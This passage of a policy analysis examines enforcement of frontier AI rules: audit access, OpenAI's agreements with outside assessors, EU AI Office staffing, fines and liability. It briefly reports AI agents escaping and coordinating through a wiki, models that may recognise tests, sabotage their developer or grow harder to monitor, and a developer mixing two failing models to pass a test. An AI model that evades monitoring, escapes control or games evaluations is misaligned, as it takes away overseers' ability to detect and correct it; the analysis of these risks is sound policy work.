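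The proposal recommends level 1 as the starting point for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4, which would require new technical methods and new ways of organising the work. For now, even a good audit cannot rule out that the developer has hidden something significant.

The July investigation is hard to place on this scale. The investigators saw records of a model's reasoning that were more detailed than almost any outsider had seen before, which is more access than level 1 normally involves. But they depended on OpenAI to assemble the data, and they could not examine the company's safeguards or decisions. Their report can therefore give little assurance about those, however much evidence it contains.

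### What OpenAI promised and what it agreed

On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match Anthropic's pledge to embed independent evaluators with the same access as employees. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements for embedded assessors with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study the safety or inner workings of AI models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz thinks the four are good choices but that the terms fall short of Altman's promise.

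Apollo's agreement is the most detailed. The table compares it with the breach investigation and an earlier pilot, in which METR and Redwood examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* is the source for the pilot's terms.

| | Breach investigation | Monitoring pilot | Apollo's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
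| People | Three | Two | Six |
| Time | Six days on site between 29 July and 16 August | 21 July to 11 August | Four months |
| Subject | Seven questions about one week | The monitoring system | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice |
| Access | About 1,300 transcripts, but not the main model | Internal code and documents, with an escort and on OpenAI's devices | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
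| Staff | Conversations that OpenAI arranged | Some technical staff | People whom OpenAI selects |
| Publication | A 91-page report that OpenAI could redact | A broad summary; the researchers could not disclose redactions on their own | Two reports; Apollo can explain how redactions affect them |

The November agreement gives Apollo far more time and a much broader subject. Apollo will assess four claims: that training didn't encourage models to subvert their developer, that tough tests don't provoke them to try, that they haven't tried during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. Each claim partly makes up for weaknesses in the others. For example, a model that recognises tests could behave well in them, but records of its internal use might still reveal attempts at subversion.

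Apollo also has a stronger right to publish than METR and Redwood had in the pilot. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can list the questions it could not assess.

Interviews with staff are a weaker part of the agreement. OpenAI chooses whom Apollo may talk to, and Apollo can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. An engineer could give Apollo the kind of tip that head nurses gave Braithwaite's inspectors only if OpenAI had chosen that engineer to be interviewed.

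The firing of the three safety researchers may make engineers even more cautious. OpenAI suspected them of leaking information about model designs to an outside safety researcher. It says it fired them for breaking clear rules on sensitive information, not for raising concerns. The researchers dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Whoever is right, other employees have learned that they can be fired over an unapproved conversation with an outsider.

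The other three agreements are less clear. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Transluce may access only the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Goodfire, which studies models' internal activations, will have "deep access" to models and systems to monitor training and help fix unwanted behaviour. An assessor that helps improve a model may later have to judge its own work. METR will have "agreed" access, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October.

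The magazine, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, argues that a truly independent assessment would not let OpenAI choose what outsiders see, approve members of their teams or set different terms for each group. The first objection is the strongest, because a company that selects the evidence can influence the conclusion without redacting anything. The different terms are easier to defend, since a group that studies activations needs different access from one that reviews documents.

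OpenAI responds that each group receives what its assessment needs, including "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". It also presents the agreements as keeping its promises under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but notes that the company did not mention Altman's stronger promise. He also notes that OpenAI gave the assessors access voluntarily.

"Employee-level access" is a vague promise because employees don't all see the same things. OpenAI, for example, had closed the July prototype to its own researchers. METR's October proposal uses a more practical measure, the access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying similar questions would normally have. The announced terms for Apollo fall short of that measure, since an employee doing the same research would presumably not need the company's confirmation before using what a colleague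 had said.

Anthropic's programme comes closer to the original pledge, at least on paper. Hindustan Times reports that in October the company announced a deal giving METR staff "employee-like access", with company hardware, office space, and internal tools and systems. Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR unless it falls into an excluded category. At OpenAI, Apollo and Transluce depend much more on advance approval. An assessor who can ask any employee a question is more likely to learn something that nobody thought to put in a briefing.

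One of Anthropic's exclusions is the architecture of its models, meaning their basic internal design, because it believes this information has a high risk of leaking. The concern is reasonable, since a competitor could save a lot of time and money by learning the design. But the fired OpenAI researchers were particularly worried about new architectures, and METR may be unable to find out whether Anthropic is moving towards one that would make its models harder to monitor.

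## Which part of enforcement limits frontier AI regulation most?

The main limit differs by law. Under the EU AI Act, it is probably detection, because the Commission can impose large fines but has few ways to tell whether a developer's safety claims are true. Under California's SB 53, the maximum fine is so small that a developer could profit from a breach even if it were certain to be caught. A shortage of skilled officials makes detection harder, and political pressure may keep governments from using their heaviest sanctions.

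Each of the four candidates would leave different signs.

| Candidate | What we would see if it were the binding constraint |
|---|---|
| Standards | Officials with all the evidence still can't say whether a developer broke a rule |
| Detection | Breaches come to light through luck, insiders or the developer's own admission |
| Capacity | Officials have legal powers and good leads but too few skilled people to follow them up |
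| Sanctions | Officials prove breaches, but developers carry on because the penalty is too small or never comes |

Frontier AI shows all of these signs to some degree, so it helps to ask which weakness would still keep compliance low if regulators fixed the others.

### Standards that developers write themselves

Regulators have little to enforce if they hold a developer to its own promises and it promises little. The California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 notes that the bill set no particular standards for what developers disclose and only required them to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Officials also knew a good deal about the July attack on Hugging Face when they concluded that OpenAI did not have to report it, which is what we would expect if the problem were the standard rather than a lack of information.

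*From Principles to Rules* recommends starting with broad principles, even though precise rules are easier to enforce. A principle might be that frontier AI systems should be safe and secure, while a rule might require developers to test for dangerous abilities by a specified protocol. Rules make it clearer what developers must do, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better to new technology and suit a regulator that doesn't yet know which safety measures work, but enforcing them is more expensive because officials have to judge each case.

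The paper therefore recommends that regulators and outside bodies closely monitor how developers apply the principles, and that governments urgently build expertise. The requirements would probably become more specific over time, and some could be written as rules now. This advice rests on several assumptions, including that the risks are poorly understood, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, and that their incentives differ from the public's. The weakest assumption is that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. This was true of Australian nursing-home inspectors, who had often been nurses, but it is less likely to be true of officials who have never trained a large model.

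If officials can see a developer's records, they can decide whether it ran the test it promised, reported an incident on time or kept its logs, all without measuring how dangerous a model is. The lack of agreed measures matters most when they must decide whether a model is safe enough to release. For the simpler duties, better standards would achieve little until officials could find out what the developer had done.

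### How two failing models can pass

Even a precise numerical standard can be impossible to enforce perfectly. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) works out mathematically which requirements a regulator can enforce if it sees only a model's outputs. The goal is a system of fees, rewards and penalties that keeps every developer who fails the requirement out of the market and brings in every developer who meets it.

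Suppose a rule requires a model to refuse more than 75% of dangerous requests about hacking and more than 75% of those about biology. A developer has two models, and neither meets the rule.

| | Hacking requests refused | Biology requests refused | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 60% | Fails |
| Model B | 60% | 100% | Fails |
| Each request goes to A or B at random | 80% | 80% | Passes |

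The developer has passed without improving either model. The regulator can't solve this by adjusting the rewards and penalties. If they make models A and B each lose $2 million on average, a random mixture of the two also loses $2 million. But an honest developer whose single model refuses 80% of each kind of request produces the same results as the mixture, so it would lose $2 million too. The regulator therefore can't keep the mixture out without also driving out the honest developer.

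Singh and colleagues proved that a requirement escapes this problem only if any mixture of failing models also fails. (More precisely, the failing results must form a closed, convex set, meaning one that includes its boundary and every mixture of its members.) A rule that the average refusal rate across both subjects must exceed 85% meets this condition. For example, models A and B each average 80%, so any mixture of them also averages 80% and fails. However, such a rule lets a developer make up for weak protection in biology with strong protection against hacking. Safety regulators often want checklists that require a pass in every subject, but these usually don't meet the condition.

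The result is a useful warning about checklists, but they still have some value. In the example, users really would get refusals 80% of the time, so some regulators might accept the mixture. The proof assumes that officials see only outputs, whereas the European Commission can ask for source code and might notice that two models were taking turns. It also doesn't cover tests that are too weak or models that recognise the test.

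### Claims that officials can't check

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, sees verification as the main gap in California's SB 53. Its *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance and leaves the state to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

Campaigners in Europe make a similar complaint. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three policy organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The letter says the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. It asks the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, such as how much computing power a developer used and what its safety tests found.

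The Commission's questions support this view. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, which it wouldn't have needed to do if it could detect incidents reliably. It also asked where the incidents had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. Another question concerned reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Other facts about the 2026 incidents also came out by irregular routes. Outside researchers found the wiki that agents had been using by guessing where the agents might meet, and the public learned of more than 80 escapes at OpenAI only after California's attorney general began to investigate. It would be unfair to judge the AI Office by these incidents, because its powers began after the July attack. But documents and remote access may not be enough to expose a weak test, and even auditors working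 on site have depended on the developer to choose much of their evidence.

The lack of fines so far doesn't prove that detection is working and sanctions are the problem. The public now knows about dozens of incidents, and no developer has yet paid a fine for them under an AI law. But governments have had only a few months to act, and the known incidents don't reveal how many remain hidden. The Gujarat experiment showed that honest audits can reduce pollution without any increase in penalties. A regulator with real but rarely used sanctions, as the Commission has, may well get the same benefit from better information.

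### Too few people, paid too little

The AI Office has about 145 staff in six teams, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Most of the staff do work other than enforcement, such as promoting the use of AI. Two of the teams matter most for enforcement.

| Group | People |
|---|---|
| AI Office, safety team (July 2026) | 38 |
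| AI Office, regulation and compliance team (July 2026) | 34 |
| Extra posts proposed for 2027 | 38 |
| Pour Demain's estimate of the need by 2030 | At least 160 |
| Britain's AI Security Institute (August 2025) | About 250, of whom about 90 technical |

Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the safety team at 36 people. In Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work*, Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said it had more than 40, mostly with technical backgrounds. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, described the extra 38 staff as a new team, but they still depended on the EU's 2027 budget.

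Christoph reports Pour Demain's estimate of 160 people and adds that independent experts qualified to evaluate frontier models are even scarcer. The estimate is more than four times the size of the present safety team and about twice that of the two teams together. Pour Demain is a policy organisation that campaigns for stronger enforcement, but a comparison with banking suggests that its estimate is reasonable. The Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people for each of the largest American banking groups. At that rate, supervising six AI developers would take 90 to 120 people. The safety team has about six people per developer if it watches only those six. *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian news report by tportal based on Politico's, says the team must also watch Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

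The EU AI Office has been slow to hire. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (2025) found that the office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, taxed very lightly, while technical staff at leading AI companies could easily earn more than $1 million a year. Recruitment took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The safety team had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, when the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, an experienced official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety.

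The new posts may not solve this. According to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), they start with one-year contracts, renewable for up to six years in total, and are open only to EU citizens. Some are for lawyers, paralegals and casework organisers, who will help the office bring cases but are unlikely to recognise a weak safety test. Experts must leave after six years, and may leave much sooner to earn more at a developer.

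Transformer puts the AI Office's budget at €46.5 million, while Britain's institute began with £100 million. The institute can pay more than normal civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. But in 2025 Britain had no equivalent AI law for the institute's many experts to enforce.

Comparable figures for the American states are scarce. SB 53 sends the reports to California's emergency office and leaves lawsuits to the attorney general, both of which have many other duties. Both the state and AI developers have hired experts on the law. One contributor to *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, has since joined the emergency office, another has joined Anthropic and a third has joined OpenAI.

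Capacity does not seem to be the main constraint. More technical staff would clearly help the AI Office, but mainly by helping it detect breaches. It can already do routine work, since it sent its first requests three weeks after its powers began. Staffing also has limits, as in the case of Silicon Valley Bank, whose supervisors issued 31 warnings and still failed to make the bank change in time.

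### Could AI tools make up the shortage?

AI may do some of this work more cheaply. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) expect AI systems to run safety evaluations, compile reports, watch for incidents and notify regulators. They also want regulators to automate some of their own tasks. A team of 38 could then read far more test records and compare every developer's answers to the same question.

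But the AI tools in the July investigation often accepted claims from the agents they were examining too readily. A regulator would probably also have to rent its best tools from the companies it supervises.

Computing power also costs money. Wired-Gov's *Dispatch from Brussels* reports a €9 million project to improve the AI Office's ability to evaluate models and monitor compliance. METR's July analysis had a list price of about $400,000, so the whole sum would buy roughly 25 similar analyses. That is enough for a few serious investigations a year but far too little for continuous checks on every developer. AI tools could therefore relieve the shortage of readers sooner than the shortage of people who can judge the tools' output.

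### What a breach saves and what it costs

The EU can impose fines large enough to matter even to the richest developers. Christoph calculates that 3% of worldwide turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is less than 0.001% of Alphabet's turnover. Even for a developer just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold, it is only 0.2%, about the share of revenue that many American nursing homes lose in fines while continuing to break the rules.

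The expected penalty is *i* × *d* × *s* × *F*. Suppose that skipping a proper safety test saves a developer $100 million a year, that its worldwide turnover is $20 billion, and that an inspector comes once a year. Then *i* × *d* × *s* is the chance that the developer pays. The table shows how high that chance must be to remove the profit from skipping the test. The calculations are illustrative, and the losses from bad publicity and withdrawal are invented.

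| What the developer stands to lose | Amount | Chance of paying needed |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 fine, one violation | $1 million | Impossible, even at 100% |
| Proposed federal fine of $250,000 a day, for one year | $91 million | Impossible, even at 100% |
| SB 53 fines, 100 violations | $100 million | 100% |
| SB 53 fine, one violation, plus $300 million in lost business | $301 million | 33% |
| EU fine of 3% of turnover | $600 million | 17% (one in six) |
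| EU fine plus six months off the European market | $2.1 billion | 5% |

The last row assumes that the developer earns 15% of its turnover in the EU and so loses $1.5 billion in sales. Its lost profit would be smaller, though damage to its reputation might make up the difference.

Repeated violations could make California's fines large enough to matter, but only if a court found many separate violations. A weak test and a false statement about it make only two.

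Court orders, unlike fines, limit the gain from a breach by stopping it. If the breach would have saved the company $100 million a year for five years and an order ends it after one, the gain falls from $500 million to $100 million. Making the company give up the remaining $100 million leaves it no worse off than if it had complied. That deters only a company that is certain to be caught, unless the court adds a penalty or bad publicity hurts the company.

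### Would a government restrict a leading company?

The EU's heaviest sanctions are written into law, but their effect depends on whether developers expect the Commission to use them. Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports that the EU insists the threat of massive fines or even bans makes the law powerful enough. According to a Politico report relayed by tportal, however, fines alone are unlikely to stop the global race, although the new powers let officials step in just before a company releases a more capable model.

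American pressure is one reason for doubt. When the Commission announced its €890 million fine on Google in July, under a digital law other than the AI Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price". Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told the Swedish business site Dagens PS (*EU blir världens AI-polis*) that Washington might treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American commercial interests.

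European governments also have their own reasons to hesitate over enforcement. WTOP News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes the EU as deeply reliant on American software companies and a distant third in AI behind the United States and China. Banning a leading model could hurt European businesses that use it while their American and Chinese competitors kept it. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, worried in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* that countries may not want to enforce rules against AI companies they are investing in for growth. American officials face the same temptation to go easy on their own companies, especially if they believe any pause would help China.

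However, the Commission fined Google despite the likely reaction. *Enforcement spotlight* (2025), from the think tank CFG, records that it had also fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million for breaches of the same law. The Commission will probably fine an AI developer if it can prove a serious breach. But none of these penalties was a ban, and the Google fine was less than a tenth of the maximum that Alphabet could face under the AI Act. The researchers and campaigners who wrote to the Commission in July argued that companies would take the law seriously only if officials imposed penalties when warranted. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind that letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

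American politics may become less of an obstacle. Uuk's newsletter cites a Financial Times report that the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, and that Brussels has renewed its push for a global agreement. Such an agreement would reduce governments' fear that restricting their own leading companies only helps rivals. But it would take years to negotiate, and each government would need a way to check that the others were complying.

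### A different limit under each law

The developer in the earlier example saves $100 million by breaking the rules. If the Commission had a 10% chance of detecting the breach and always imposed the maximum fine when it did, the expected penalty would be only $60 million. Detection would then limit enforcement most, unless officials were also willing to take the model off the market.

If the detection rate rose to 40% and the Commission fined half of the breaches it found, the expected penalty would be $120 million, enough to deter. But if political pressure meant that the Commission punished only one proven breach in ten, the expected penalty would fall to $24 million, and sanctions would be the constraint instead. Nobody knows the real rates, but the Commission's record of fining technology companies makes detection the more likely constraint, at least while fines are enough and nobody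 needs to ban a model.

Better detection alone can't make this breach unprofitable under SB 53, because the cap on fines is too low. The law can still deter developers that care about their reputation or want to be seen obeying the law, and for them detection matters more than the cap. New York's slightly higher fines will also be too low to make the breach unprofitable.

California's suit against OpenAI avoids the cap by using older laws, but its main difficulty is the lack of a specific standard. The constraint under the White House Accord is that it carries no legal sanction.

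### The case for waiting

All of this assumes that governments should impose binding rules on frontier developers now, which many people dispute. O'Keefe and Frazier, who place themselves on opposite sides of that debate, describe the case for waiting. Experts disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are and which safety measures would prevent them. Rules written too early could commit the industry to the wrong technology and favour large companies over start-ups.

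Paperwork and quality checks can be very expensive. California estimated that companies would initially spend about $55 billion to comply with its consumer privacy law. Quality rules for American nuclear plants have added an estimated 23% to the cost of their concrete and 41% to the cost of their steel. These figures don't measure what AI rules would cost.

O'Keefe and Frazier propose a compromise they call an automatability trigger. A legislature would pass a rule now, but the rule would take effect only once AI could do most of the compliance work below a set cost. This would help more with administrative costs, such as writing reports, than with substantive ones, such as redesigning a model or delaying its release. The rule could also take effect too late, because the AI progress that makes compliance cheap may make models more dangerous first.

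*Trust but Verify* defends SB 53 on the grounds that the law gathers evidence for later rules. This is a good answer to the argument for waiting, but only if the state can check the evidence it receives. The objections to early regulation apply mainly to detailed standards and heavy penalties. Letting the state read test records or rerun a test takes up companies' time and creates some risk of leaks, but it doesn't require them to build models in a particular way. Someone who thinks binding safety rules are premature can therefore still support better detection.

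### The case for liability

Others would rather make developers pay for the harm they cause. Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar, calls liability the "indispensable core" of AI governance in the title of a 2025 paper that O'Keefe and Frazier cite. Under liability, a developer decides how to make its model safe and pays damages if the model hurts someone. This is attractive when the developer knows more than the inspector, because the developer has a reason to use what it knows about its own model and officials don't have to know in advance what a good test looks like.

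Suppose a shortcut saves a developer $100 million but creates a 10% chance of $2 billion in damage. If victims can prove their case, the developer's expected liability is $200 million, twice what the shortcut saves, so it has good reason to avoid the shortcut even if no inspector visits. Lawsuits also let victims demand internal documents, which may reveal problems that an inspection missed.

The calculation changes for a catastrophe. Suppose the shortcut creates a 0.1% chance of $200 billion in damage. The expected harm is again $200 million, but a developer with $50 billion in assets can pay at most $50 billion, so it expects to lose only $50 million and takes the shortcut. Victims might also struggle to prove which model caused the harm, or whether better testing would have prevented it. Few people have a reason to sue over an escape that hurts nobody, even if it suggests that something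 much worse could happen.

Governments could require developers to insure themselves against larger losses. A risky developer would then pay for its risk through the premium before anything went wrong. But to set the premium, the insurer would have to judge how well the developer tests its models, and it would have as much trouble recognising a weak test as the AI Office does.
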